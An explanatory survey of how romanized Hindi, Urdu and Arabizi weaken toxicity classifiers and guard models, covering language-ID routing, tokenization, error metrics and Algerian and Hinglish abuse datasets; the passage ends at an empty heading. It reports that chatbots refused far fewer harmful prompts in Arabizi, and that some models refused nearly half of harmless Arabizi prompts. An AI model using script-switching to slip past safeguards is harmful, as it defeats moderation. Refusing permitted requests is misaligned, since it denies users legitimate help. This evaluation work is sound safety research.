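# Romanized and transliterated text as a blind spot of safety and toxicity classifiers

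## Romanized writing and how safety classifiers read it

Romanized text is writing in Latin letters in a language that normally uses another script. Many Hindi speakers type this way, as do many Pakistanis writing Urdu. Arabic speakers have Arabizi, which uses digits for some sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. Most romanized writing is ordinary chat, comments and questions, but some of it is abusive or asks for something dangerous. Platforms and AI companies try to catch those messages with safety classifiers, which are models that label text as harmful or acceptable. Developers have trained these models mostly on English and on text in native scripts. Several classifiers miss more harmful text when the same words are written in Latin letters, though the results are mixed.

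A Hindi speaker who expects a visitor could type any of the first three lines below. The fourth is the English translation.

| Form | Text | Language | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | मेरा दोस्त कल आ रहा है | Hindi | Devanagari |
| Romanized Hindi | mera dost kal aa raha hai | Hindi | Latin |
| Hinglish | mera friend kal aa raha hai | Hindi with an English word | Latin |
| English | My friend is coming tomorrow | English | Latin |

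The two Hindi lines contain the same words in the same order and sound identical when read aloud. Converting one to the other is transliteration, which changes the script but keeps the language. Producing the English line requires translation, which replaces the words. Romanized Hindi shares very little with English beyond the alphabet. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) points out that the vocabulary and grammar of "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") are entirely Hindi.

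The Hinglish line replaces "dost" with "friend". This is code-mixing, the use of words from two or more languages in one message. It doesn't depend on the alphabet used. For example, मेरा फ़्रेंड कल आ रहा है mixes the same two languages in Devanagari. Online, code-mixing and romanization often occur together. *I am borrowing ya mixing?* (Bali, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) quotes a Facebook comment, "agar aap BJP ke follower hain to is page ko like karen", which asks followers of the BJP, an Indian political party, to like a page. Here "to" and "is" are Hindi words meaning "then" and "this".

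Linguists also romanize, but they follow formal rules. Brandt (2020), in *From a Symbol of Colonial Conquest to the Scripta Franca*, names two schemes for South Asian languages, the Hunterian system and the International Alphabet of Sanskrit Transliteration. Applied strictly, the second turns the example into "merā dosta kala ā rahā hai", with a bar over each long *a* and the unspoken vowels that the Devanagari letters carry. When texting, people instead spell roughly by ear. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, show that typists write the same Devanagari nasal sign as *m* in "sampurn" (complete) and as *n* in "sanskrit".

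No dictionary sets the romanized spelling of Hindi and Urdu words, so writers spell the same word in different ways. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) lists "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" and "sumpoorn" as spellings of the word for "complete", all used in both languages. The variation has limits, and *How, When, and Why Hindi-Urdu Speakers Use the Roman Script* (Karamali, 2026) found the match between letters and sounds "remarkably consistent". But a word with three or four sounds that can each be spelled two ways can still appear in a dozen forms.

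### Why people type this way, and how many do

Keyboards are the usual explanation for romanized writing, but they only partly explain it. Madhani, Parthan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Aksharantar* that most people in the region are comfortable with the Latin layout, and that many speak several languages and would have to learn a separate layout for each. Phones and websites have also lacked fonts for some scripts. However, Google's keyboard team reported in *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) that many Indian users strongly prefer Latin letters for languages such as Hindi even when they have a fully working native-script keyboard. Its user studies suggested that Latin spelling can seem trendier. Roark and colleagues note that Urdu speakers also romanize, even though Urdu is relatively easy to type in its own script.

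Romanized text can also reach more readers. India's constitutionally listed languages use 13 scripts between them, and Brandt argues that the Latin script is the only one that formally educated people can read across all of South Asia. Someone who can follow Hindi films but doesn't read Devanagari comfortably can still read romanized Hindi. Social habit is another reason people use the Latin script. In workshops in Pakistan for *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of chatbots for menstrual health, every participant avoided the Urdu script online and found Roman Urdu more convenient. Karamali's participants generally called the Latin script easier or more socially acceptable, although many who used it had a low opinion of it.

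No reliable count exists of how many people write this way. *The Invisible Gap* puts the number in the hundreds of millions, which is plausible for a region of this size, but Google's team wrote in 2019 that almost no public data exist on what people type in private chats. The most informative recent figures come from WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health nonprofit. For *Script Gap* (2025), Khullar, Desai and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations. Of the 860 in Hindi, 702 were romanized, or 82% (the paper's text gives 83%). The share was 73% in Telugu and 64% in Punjabi, but only 45% in Kannada, 41% in Nepali and 39% in Marathi. The team stratified the sample, so these shares may not exactly match those in the full set of conversations, and people who write to a pregnancy helpline are not a cross-section of Indian internet users. Still, the shares vary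 so much between languages that a single figure for "Indian languages" would mislead.

Older figures need more care because they can include English. About 93% of the posts that Bali and colleagues collected from four public Facebook pages in October 2013 used only the Latin script, but that includes posts written in English. In the hand-annotated part of the collection, English sentences outnumbered Hindi ones by 698 to 398. Karamali's slides, *The Developing Orthographic Conventions of Roman Hindi-Urdu*, cite the same collection for the claim that 84% of Hindi Facebook posts used the Latin script. That figure matches the share of all words in Latin script, including English ones, so it doesn't measure Hindi alone. In contrast, The Diplomat's *The Story of India's Many Scripts* (2019) described a then-recent surge of native-script writing on Indian social media, especially in Devanagari.

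### From message to score

Safety classifiers come in two main kinds. Toxicity classifiers score posts and comments for abuse, insult or hate, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform chooses a threshold above which it hides the comment or sends it to a human moderator. Guard models screen the prompts that users send to a chatbot and the answers it returns. Many guard models are language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category of harm.

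Either kind can be the last stage of a longer pipeline. A typical pipeline identifies the language of the message, routes the message to a classifier for that language, splits the text into small units and computes a score. Pipelines vary, and one that uses a single multilingual classifier can skip the routing step.

Language identification is nearly trivial in native script. Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, so a single character is usually enough to tell them apart. When both are written in Latin letters, they share an alphabet and most of the short letter sequences that fast identification software relies on.

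Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023) built a benchmark, *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, with separate tests for native-script and romanized text. The native-script test combines existing collections with new professional translations. For the romanized test, they took sentences in 11 languages that native speakers had romanized for an earlier dataset and removed about 7%, mostly bare names and English loanwords that no one could assign to a language. For ten more languages, they asked annotators to write sentences in Latin letters however came naturally. The romanized test omits Santali because the annotators they contacted did not use the Latin script for it.

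They then trained their own identifier. Almost no romanized text was publicly available, so they produced training data by running native-script sentences through a transliteration model. A fast, simple classifier got 98.6% right on the native-script test, but the same type of classifier got only 71.5% right on the romanized test. Adding a neural model for the doubtful cases raised that to 80.4% but cut throughput from about 37,000 sentences a second to 10.

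Results varied widely between languages. The combined system recognized 97% of romanized Kannada sentences but only 53% of Hindi and 46% of Urdu. The fast classifier alone recognized 16% of Hindi sentences. Most of the confusion was between closely related languages, such as Hindi with Urdu, Punjabi and Maithili. Inputs under ten words had the worst results, which is a problem for chat messages. The two test sets do not contain exactly the same sentences or languages, so the 18-point gap is only an approximate measure of the script's effect. The sentences are also clean and don't mix languages, so real Hinglish could well be harder.

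Much of this gap has since closed. The transliteration model had romanized each word the same way every time, so the training data lacked the variety of real typing. Benton and colleagues generated training text with several plausible spellings per word, added some romanized text from the web, and reached 92.2% on the same benchmark with a simple, fast classifier. On a separate development set, the varied spellings raised the share of Hindi sentences recognized from 60% to 86% and the share of Urdu sentences from 43% to 65%, but a third of the Urdu sentences were still labeled as the wrong language.

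Such a mistake becomes a safety problem in **routing**, when the pipeline uses the language label to choose a classifier. If the identifier labels "mera dost kal aa raha hai" as Urdu, the pipeline may send it to a classifier trained only on text in Arabic script. If the label is English, the message goes to an English classifier, and if the label is a language the platform doesn't support, the message may get no check at all. A pipeline can also convert the message back to native script before classifying it. Khullar and colleagues tried this on their health messages, which language models had to sort by urgency. Conversion raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 and that of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, from 70.5 to 78.0, about level with their scores on messages originally in native script. (The score is weighted F1, a blend of the precision and recall explained below.) Conversion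 works only if the pipeline picks the right script.

Language identification also causes problems earlier, when developers assemble training data. They commonly discard web text whose language the software cannot identify with confidence, and romanized text tends to fail this check. Benton and colleagues note that mC4, a large multilingual web collection, includes romanized text in only one South Asian language, Hindi. Such collections contain too little romanized text to train language identifiers and classifiers to handle it well, so the next round of filtering removes it again.

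**Tokenization** comes next. Most language models do not work on whole words. A tokenizer cuts text into subword tokens, fragments from a fixed vocabulary that its developers derived from the commonest letter sequences in a large body of text. A frequent word may be one token, while a rare word or an unusual spelling breaks into several. The following split of three spellings of "complete" is schematic and does not come from any particular tokenizer:

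| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| sampoorn | samp + oorn |
| sampuran | samp + uran |
| sumpoorn | sump + oorn |

To a Hindi speaker this is one word. The model receives three different sequences, one of which begins with an English word for a drainage pit, and it has to learn from examples that they are equivalent. If the training data contained only the Devanagari form, it had no occasion to. (Byte-level models, which read text as raw bytes, avoid the fixed vocabulary but still have to learn that the spellings match.)

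Whether romanized text needs more tokens than native script depends on the tokenizer. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran about 10,000 Wikipedia strings per language through nine tokenizers, both in native script and as romanized by native speakers. Romanized Hindi needed 0.40 times as many tokens as Devanagari with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.76 times as many with that of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also reports higher counts for romanized text with its own tokenizer. Hindi rose from 1.65 tokens per word in native script to 2.73 romanized, and Tamil from 2.31 to 5.96. The romanized texts in this second study followed ITRANS, a formal scheme that puts capital letters inside words, so the figures may not carry over to everyday typing.

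Token counts are a poor guide to how well a model understands text. GPT-4's tokenizer looks efficient on romanized Hindi mainly because it is so inefficient on Devanagari, where it uses roughly one token per character. A safety classifier's performance depends more on whether its labeled training data contained these token sequences.

**Scoring** can then miss abuse or flag harmless text. An abusive word that never appeared in training adds little to the score, and the message stays below the threshold. A harmless Hindi word that looks like an offensive English one can raise the score. Even "to" and "is" in the Facebook comment above carry English associations unrelated to their Hindi meanings. If developers chose the threshold using English comments, it may be wrong for romanized text even where the model ranks messages sensibly.

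The results for the health messages suggest how unevenly romanization can affect accuracy, though the task is different. Khullar and colleagues had models label each message an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. Averaged over four strong models, the share of real emergencies recognized fell only slightly, from 66.8% in native script to 65.4% in romanized text. The share of non-emergencies labelled as emergencies nearly doubled, from 3.8% to 7.4%, and the share labelled too vague rose from 12.8% to 25.2%. A classifier with only two labels has no "too vague" option, so its uncertain cases must become either misses or false alarms, depending largely on the threshold.

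### Counting errors

Suppose 1,000 romanized messages include 100 harmful and 900 acceptable ones, and three invented classifiers label them all.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Acceptable messages flagged (of 900) | 45 | 360 | 0 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| Precision | 64% | 20% | undefined |
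| Accuracy | 93.5% | 63% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that a classifier labels acceptable, and recall is the share it labels harmful. Classifier A misses 20 of 100 harmful messages, so its recall is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable messages that a classifier labels harmful, which for A is 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful. A flags 125 messages, of which 80 are harmful, so its precision is 64%.

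F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Classifier A has an F1 of 0.71 on the harmful class and 0.96 on the acceptable class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.84. Both classes count equally in it, whatever their size, so it is low for classifier C, which labels everything acceptable and still has an accuracy of 90%.

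B misses half as much harm as A, so a study that reported only recall would rank it first. But B flags 315 more harmless messages than A to catch ten more harmful ones, and four of every five messages it flags are harmless. A platform that automatically removed flagged posts would delete 40% of harmless romanized messages. That trade-off might be acceptable when screening for a very grave and very rare danger, but B is plainly worse for everyday comments. A classifier can produce B's results without any understanding of the language, by treating unfamiliar text as suspect.

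Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are, which makes it hard to compare between studies. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, A would have the same miss rate and false-alarm rate as before, but its precision would fall to about 14%. Many research datasets contain far more abuse than ordinary traffic, so precision and F1 scores measured on them tend to be higher than a platform could expect.

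### What a paired test isolates

If a classifier misses 20% of the harm in a set of Devanagari posts and 35% in a set of romanized ones, the gap may come from the script or from other differences between the sets. The people who romanize may be younger, joke more, mix in more English or argue about other things, and the annotators may have applied the label "harmful" differently in each set. A paired test removes these other explanations by giving the classifier the same item in two or more written forms, with the same meaning and correct label.

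The native-script and romanized messages in Khullar and colleagues' WhatsApp sample came from different conversations, so a gap in scores could have reflected differences in what people asked. To rule this out, they had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, into six languages in both scripts. Across five models, weighted F1 averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions.

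Comparing totals can understate how much romanization changes a classifier's verdicts. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful items in native script and 70 in romanized form, it may have missed ten of the original 80 and caught no new ones, or missed 25 and caught 15 new ones. In the second case, the verdict depends on the script for 40 items, four times the difference between the totals. Researchers who send both versions straight to the classifier also skip language identification and routing, so their results leave out harmful messages that a platform would miss because they never reached the right model.

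The weak point of a romanized test set is usually the romanization itself. A machine can easily convert thousands of test items, but it spells more regularly than people do. Madhani and colleagues measured the effect by running their language identifier on two romanized versions of the same test sentences. It identified the language of 80.4% of the sentences romanized by people and 96.0% of those romanized by the transliteration model that had also produced the identifier's training data. Both versions used the Latin alphabet, so the difference of about 16 points came from spelling.

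## Arabizi and spelling without a standard

Arabic speakers began typing Arabic in Latin letters in the late twentieth century, when most phones and chat programs could handle nothing else. Many Arabic sounds have an obvious Latin letter, such as *b* for ب and *m* for م. For sounds that don't, writers used numerals, mostly chosen for their shape. The digit 3 looks like a mirrored ع, a consonant made deep in the throat, and 7 looks a little like ح, a strongly breathed *h*. An Egyptian might type "ana raye7 el gam3a el sa3a 3 el 3asr", meaning "I'm going to college at 3 pm". The digit 3 occurs four times here, three times as a consonant and once as the hour. Some text-cleaning routines strip out numbers before a message is classified, which would damage "raye7" and the three words spelled with a 3.

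Vowels are largely optional in Arabizi. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, and Arabizi writers can include them or not. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah et al., 2026) gives "7abibi", "7abebe", "7bibi" and "7bbi" as spellings of the word for "my love". The last spelling omits the word's short vowel and one of its two long vowels.

Writers also borrow spelling habits from French or English, whichever is the main European language where they live. In the team's survey, Algerians spelled ش, the first sound in "ship", as *ch* 55 times and *sh* twice, while Egyptians spelled it *sh* 23 times and never *ch*. Writers tend to spell a long *u* as *ou* in Tunisia and as *o* or *oo* in Egypt.

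Because each word involves many spelling choices, it can be written in many ways. Keleg and colleagues cite a 2014 count of 69 spellings of "inshallah" ("God willing") in a single corpus of Algerian comments. One spelling can also stand for several words. "Matar" can mean airport (مطار) or rain (مطر), because the Latin *a* represents both the long vowel, which Arabic script writes, and the short one, which it omits. The letter *t* also represents two different Arabic consonants. The meaning of a numeral can also vary by country. In Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, 8 can stand for غ, a sound close to a French *r*, but in Algeria and Morocco it stands for a plain *h*. A human reader resolves these ambiguities from context and from knowing where the writer comes from, but a classifier usually has only the context, and its tokenizer may have split each variant into different pieces.

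### Who still writes it

Most research on processing Arabic text has treated Arabizi as a stopgap that better phones would make unnecessary. Keleg and colleagues tested that assumption with an online survey of Arabic speakers, run in Arabic, English and French between June and August 2025. They recruited by snowball sampling, in which each contact passes the invitation on, starting from X, LinkedIn, their own networks and the mailing lists of three language-technology communities. They collected 189 responses, and 170 people completed both the questionnaire and a spelling task. The comparison between countries uses the 144 respondents from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia.

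Respondents in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia were split between those who saw a use for Arabizi only in limited contexts and those who preferred it to Arabic script. In Algeria and Egypt, most respondents saw a use for it only in limited contexts (13 of 21 Algerians and 22 of 33 Egyptians), while two Algerians and six Egyptians thought nobody should ever use it.

Despite these similar opinions, behavior differed considerably between countries. Ten Egyptians had stopped using Arabizi altogether, compared with one or none in each of the other four countries, and the difference between Egypt's pattern of use and each of the others was statistically significant. When replying to a message, Egyptians tended to use Arabic script whichever script the sender had chosen, while Moroccans and Tunisians were more inclined to use Arabizi regardless of the sender's choice. Algerians and Lebanese tended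 to match the sender.

Across the five countries surveyed, more respondents said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they started texting than said it had grown. A 2022 study of a Tunisian web forum also found that the share of comments in Arabizi was shrinking. But in each country except Egypt, four to six respondents said their use had grown considerably. Egypt had the steepest decline in the survey, though a 2024 master's thesis found Arabizi widespread among Egyptians aged 17 to 23.

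The reasons people gave suggest that some of this use will last. Among the 91 who left comments, 13 said Arabizi was faster to type and 11 said it saved them from switching keyboards when they mixed languages. Eight said that some people, including Arabs raised abroad, can't read Arabic script at all. The most common complaint, from 15 people, was the loss of Arabic proficiency and cultural identity.

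The survey shows that a fair number of people with good Arabic keyboards still choose Latin letters, and that a moderator who judged demand by Egypt alone would probably misjudge it in Morocco. It doesn't estimate how common Arabizi is in any country. The sample is small, and recruitment favored researchers, students and AI enthusiasts, most of them between their mid-twenties and mid-forties. It includes few teenagers and few people from the Gulf. The team says the trends may not hold for whole populations.

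### Regular within a dialect, different between dialects

For the spelling task, native speakers proposed everyday words from each of the five countries, and respondents typed the words from their own dialect as they would in a chat. The lexicon has 210 words, 40 to 45 per dialect, with an average of about 21 responses each.

Respondents agreed more than the 69 forms of "inshallah" would suggest. Egyptian words averaged only 5.3 spellings across about 25 responses each, and Tunisian words averaged 6.2 across about 29. Lebanese words averaged 3.8, but only about 13 people spelled each one, and fewer writers will produce fewer variants. All 25 Egyptians who typed the word for "question" wrote "so2al". Algerians used several spellings of the same word, and only seven people chose the most common one, "sou2al". Agreement was weakest on words like the Algerian one for coriander, which 21 people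 spelled in about a dozen ways.

Keleg and colleagues then matched the Arabic letters to the Latin letters and digits that respondents had chosen. Almost all respondents wrote ع as 3. The most common choice for ح in every country was 7, although many people wrote *h* instead. The spelling of other letters varied by country, and the table gives the usual choices for five of them.

| Letter | Algeria | Egypt | Lebanon | Morocco | Tunisia |
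|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ش (as in "ship") | ch | sh | sh, sometimes ch | ch | ch |
| خ (as in "loch") | kh | 5, sometimes kh | kh or 5 | kh | 5 or kh |
| ج | j, sometimes dj | g | j | j | j |
| ق | 9 | 2 or q | 2 | 9 | 9, sometimes g |
| غ | gh | gh, 8 or 3' | gh or 8 | gh | gh or 8 |

Much of the regularity comes from people spelling each word as they pronounce it, as the row for ق shows. In Cairo, speakers usually pronounce this letter as a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh", and write it as 2, so "she says" is most often "bet2ol". But in the word for "law", most of the Egyptians wrote a *q*, as in "qanoon". Because pronunciation differs between dialects, spellings also differ by country. The word رقيق ("thin" or "delicate"), which looks the same in Arabic script whatever the dialect, was "r9i9" for 11 of 21 Algerians and 14 of 21 Moroccans, but "r2i2" for 8 of 14 Lebanese.

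A second experiment tested whether readers notice. The team picked tweets in everyday dialect that were valid in at least two of the five countries, so that the words would reveal little about the writer's country. Two people from each country typed in Arabizi the sentences that were valid in their own dialect. After removing some with typing errors, the team had 189 sentences, each with several versions. The same ten people then judged whether each version could have come from someone in their own country.

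Most participants accepted over 90% of the versions from their own country, though the Algerians and Tunisians showed some hesitation. They generally rejected versions from other countries, but the rate varied by country pair. The two Algerians rejected between 41 and 45 of the 50 versions from each Lebanese writer, but accepted between 37 and 41 of the 46 from each Moroccan writer as possibly Algerian. Only one of the two Moroccans accepted most of the Algerian versions, while the other rejected most of them.

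With two writers per country, apparent national habits could be personal ones. The judges also saw their own spellings among the versions from their country, which would raise the acceptance rates. The data is less useful for safety classifiers because the team removed 13 sentences with expletives or inappropriate language before the typing began. Insults may follow the same spelling patterns as the words for coriander and law, but neither resource measures this.

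### Abusive comments from Algeria

Most work on detecting abuse in Arabizi is a few years old, and much of it comes from Algeria. For *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language* (2022), Boucherit and Abainia collected 10,258 comments on contentious posts from public Facebook pages and groups about sport and politics. The comments were in Arabic script, Arabizi or both. Two native speakers labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers discarded 1,509 comments that were unclear or entirely in another language, leaving 8,749. Of these, 4,188 were normal, 3,227 offensive (hateful, aggressive or insulting towards someone) and 1,334 abusive (containing swearing or sexual content).

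They trained six classifiers on 90% of the corpus and tested them on the rest, first with offensive and abusive comments merged into one class and then with all three labels. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine are simple methods that classify a comment by the words it contains. FastText is a light classifier that learns word representations, and the last two models are larger neural networks. The bottom row shows the accuracy of always picking the most common label, calculated from the label counts for the whole corpus.

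| Classifier | Accuracy, two labels | Accuracy, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Support vector machine | 74.4% | 66.9% |
| FastText | 71.6% | 64.8% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 71.0% | 51.8% |
| Convolutional network | 52.3% | 34.7% |
| BiLSTM network | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| Always the commonest label | 52.1% | 47.9% |

The two neural networks did about as well as always guessing the same label when there were two labels, and worse when there were three. Boucherit and Abainia blame the small training set and the lack of standard spelling. Their classifiers treated each word as a unit, so a new spelling of a known insult was an unknown word. Boucherit and Abainia suggest using short runs of letters instead, since variants of a word tend to share their consonants.

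That explanation is plausible, but the results can't confirm it. The team reports accuracy for the whole corpus and does not say how many comments were in each script, so Arabizi could account for most of the errors or few of them. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the classifiers missed abuse or flagged harmless comments. Some of the errors probably have nothing to do with spelling, because people also found the labels difficult to apply. The first two annotators agreed on 83% of the comments finally labelled abusive and only about 73% of those labelled offensive.

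Guellil, Adeel and colleagues (2021) built a corpus of hate speech against women for *Sexism detection*. They gathered 373,984 comments from 335 YouTube videos about women and had three native Arabic speakers label a random 5,000. The comments were in standard Arabic and Algerian dialect, in both Arabic and Latin script, with some French and English. They kept only the 3,798 comments on which all three annotators agreed, 792 of them hateful.

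Their best classifier on this set, a convolutional network, had an F1 score of 86%, but it missed 44% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. The score was high despite these misses because it was weighted by class size, and nearly four-fifths of the comments were harmless. When the team cut the harmless comments to 1,006 to balance the classes, the best model, a BiLSTM, missed 19% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Its weighted F1 score was 85%, almost the same as before, despite the very different error rates.

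Both sets of numbers probably overstate how well the classifiers would work on a platform, because dropping every comment that divided the annotators removed many of the hard cases a platform would still have to judge. Guellil and colleagues also warn that classifying Arabizi without first converting it to Arabic script could give wrong results, because conversion helped in their earlier work on sentiment. They did not test conversion on the sexism corpus, and like the Facebook study, they give no scores by script.

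### One dialect's data and another's spelling

Algeria is prominent here because more data is available for it. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) reviewed 54 Arabic datasets of toxic language and found that dataset builders usually discard text in Latin letters. It lists eight datasets that contain Arabizi, only three of them entirely in it, and most of the material is Algerian. The review's one Moroccan and one Tunisian dataset carry no Arabizi label, and neither do the three specific to the Gulf or Saudi Arabia. Moroccan coverage has since improved somewhat with *Moroccan Darija Offensive Language Detection Dataset* (Ibrahimi and Mourhir, 2023), which contains 20,402 sentences from Twitter and YouTube in Arabic and Latin script, 37.8% of them offensive.

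The survey's spelling results suggest that a classifier trained on Algerian comments could see *ch*, *ou* and 9 often enough to learn them well, because writers within a dialect spell fairly consistently. A few thousand comments might cover the most common spellings of the most common insults. But Lebanese comments would have *sh* and 2 in place of *ch* and 9. A classifier that works with whole words would treat "r2i2" as an unknown word, however often it had seen "r9i9". Moroccan comments should cause less trouble, judging by how often Algerian readers took Moroccan spelling for their own.

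The dialects also differ in vocabulary, which would add to the problem in either script. Arabizi makes matching harder still because it spells out differences in pronunciation that a shared Arabic spelling hides, so even a word that two dialects have in common may fail to match.

There is little direct evidence on how Arabizi spelling affects classifiers, so this account is mostly inferred from how people spell. The most relevant study is *Offensive Language Detection in Arabizi* (Bensalem, Mout and Rosso, 2023). They combined the Arabizi examples from four existing datasets, reduced the labels to "offensive" and "not offensive", and released the result as a new dataset. It covers more than one dialect and draws on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. They identify dialect variation and generalization to new domains as sources of difficulty. These two are hard to separate in a merged dataset because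 the platform, topic and annotator often change along with the dialect.

A paired test of dialect spellings would separate them. The survey's parallel sentences could serve as a template, but someone would have to add harmful items. Keleg and colleagues recommend evaluating content moderation on Arabizi from speakers of different dialects. Their letter counts could also help developers who generate training data automatically. A converter with a single letter table would produce one country's spelling at best, while one with separate letter frequencies for each dialect would come closer to how people type.

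### Guard models since 2025

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how much harmful content a guard model misses in everyday Arabizi. The closest is in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), but GPT-4o-mini produced its Arabizi prompts, and the guard model judged whether a chatbot's answer was a refusal, not whether a message was harmful.

The guard, Qwen3Guard, is a reasonably strong choice for Arabic. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, it classified the safety of 84.7% of responses correctly, well ahead of the best general-purpose Arabic model in the same role. Zbib and colleagues checked its refusal labels against human judgments of 300 responses. The labels matched the human judgments 87.5% to 95% of the time for standard Arabic, Egyptian, Levantine and deliberately noisy Arabic text, but 77.5%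 of the time for Arabizi.

The gap is based on few examples. The team doesn't give the size of each group, but the percentages fit 40 responses per form, which would mean nine errors on Arabizi compared with two to five on each of the others. Aya Expanse, a general multilingual model doing the same job, got 87.5% of the Arabizi responses right, so the task was possible. But people also found Arabizi harder, with the two human annotators agreeing on only 75% of those responses, compared with 89% overall.

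The team also measured how five Arabic-capable chatbots responded to 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in Arabizi. They then tested versions fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The harmful prompts used in that training were all in standard Arabic.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | After fine-tuning | Harmless prompts refused | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 88.6% | 49.6% | 57.1% |
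| ALLaM 7B | 70.0% | 74.8% | 45.0% | 43.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 43.8% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.9% | 34.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% |

Before fine-tuning, Fanar and the two Qwen models refused far fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi than in standard Arabic versions of the same set. Llama and ALLaM still refused most of the harmful Arabizi prompts, but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones, which suggests they were responding more to the Arabizi itself than to harmful content. Fine-tuning helped only partly. The fine-tuned models refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts in a larger, human-written collection that is mostly standard Arabic, but none reached 90% in Arabizi. Zbib and colleagues suspect the cause is the lack of Arabizi in the training data, but they did not test this by training a version with it.

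A chatbot that didn't refuse may have misunderstood the prompt and answered with something irrelevant, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that it gave dangerous help. All the rates in the table depend on Qwen3Guard's labels, which were least reliable for Arabizi. Annotators found 22 of 30 sampled Arabizi prompts natural or mostly natural, six understandable but odd, and two invalid or changed in meaning. The Egyptian and Levantine conversions each had 27 natural or mostly natural prompts out of 30.

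## Hate speech detection in Hinglish posts

Researchers began labelling Hinglish tweets for hate speech in 2018. Unlike the Algerian datasets, which mix Arabic and Latin script, the early Hinglish ones are in Latin letters, so classifiers' scores on them reflect performance on romanized text. But they don't include the same posts in Devanagari, so researchers can't use them to measure how much harder the Latin letters make the task.

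### Four collections of tweets

For *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection* (2018), Bohra, Vijay and colleagues searched five years of tweets for hashtags and keywords about politics, protests and riots. They retrieved 112,718 tweets and kept 4,575 after removing noise and tweets written only in English or only in Hindi.

Two more collections followed the same year. For *Detecting Offensive Tweets in Hindi-English Code-Switched Language*, Mathur, Shah and colleagues (2018) built HEOT by searching for profane Hinglish words in November and December 2017. For *Did you offend me?*, Mathur, Sawhney and colleagues (2018) built HOT from trending hashtags and the accounts of athletes, politicians, news channels and film stars, keeping 3,189 of 25,667 tweets.

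The fourth collection comes from HASOC, a competition in which teams build classifiers for a shared dataset. Satapara, Modha and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021: Conversational Hate Speech Detection in Code-mixed language*. They picked Twitter threads by hand from controversies likely to attract hate, including a dispute over caste and Twitter's conflict with the Indian government over new internet rules.

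| | Bohra et al. | HEOT | HOT | HASOC 2021, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 4,575 | 3,679 | 3,189 | About 7,000 |
| Labels | 1,661 hate, 2,914 normal | 323 hateful, 1,942 abusive, 1,414 neither | 303 hateful, 1,765 abusive, 1,121 neither | Hateful or offensive, or neither |
| Annotators | 2 | 10 | 3, plus an expert for 386 tweets | At least 2 per post |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.982 | Not reported | 0.83 | 0.47 |
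| Best original score | 71.7% accuracy | 83.9% accuracy, 0.714 macro-F1 | 0.895 F1 | About 0.74 macro-F1 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. A value of 0.982 is very high for a judgment as subjective as hate speech. The 50 reference tweets given to the two annotators may have helped them agree. The label was also broad, as one of the paper's examples of hate speech is a threat against the writer's manager, which would not count under definitions that require an attack on a group.

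HASOC's annotators had to mark a reply as hateful if it supported hate in the tweet it answered, even when its own words were harmless. They agreed on about 74% of posts. Some of the classifiers' errors on this dataset therefore come from missing context or disputed labels, regardless of spelling. The dataset also includes posts in Devanagari. One team converted Latin-script words to Devanagari before classifying them, and another did the reverse. The organizers' simple baseline had a macro-F1 of 0.63.

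Bohra and colleagues' best classifier, a support vector machine, was only eight points more accurate than always answering "normal", which would be right 63.7% of the time. It used short runs of letters, whole words, punctuation, negations and a list of 177 hate words. Runs of letters alone reached 71.6%, compared with 70.1% for words alone, which slightly supports the idea that they handle variable spelling better. But with a different classifier, a random forest, words did better, at 69.9% to 66.8%. The list of hate words alone reached only 64.2%, even though the team had drawn it from the same tweets. The paper reports only accuracy, so the share of hate speech that the classifiers missed is unknown.

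### Converting Hinglish to English, word by word

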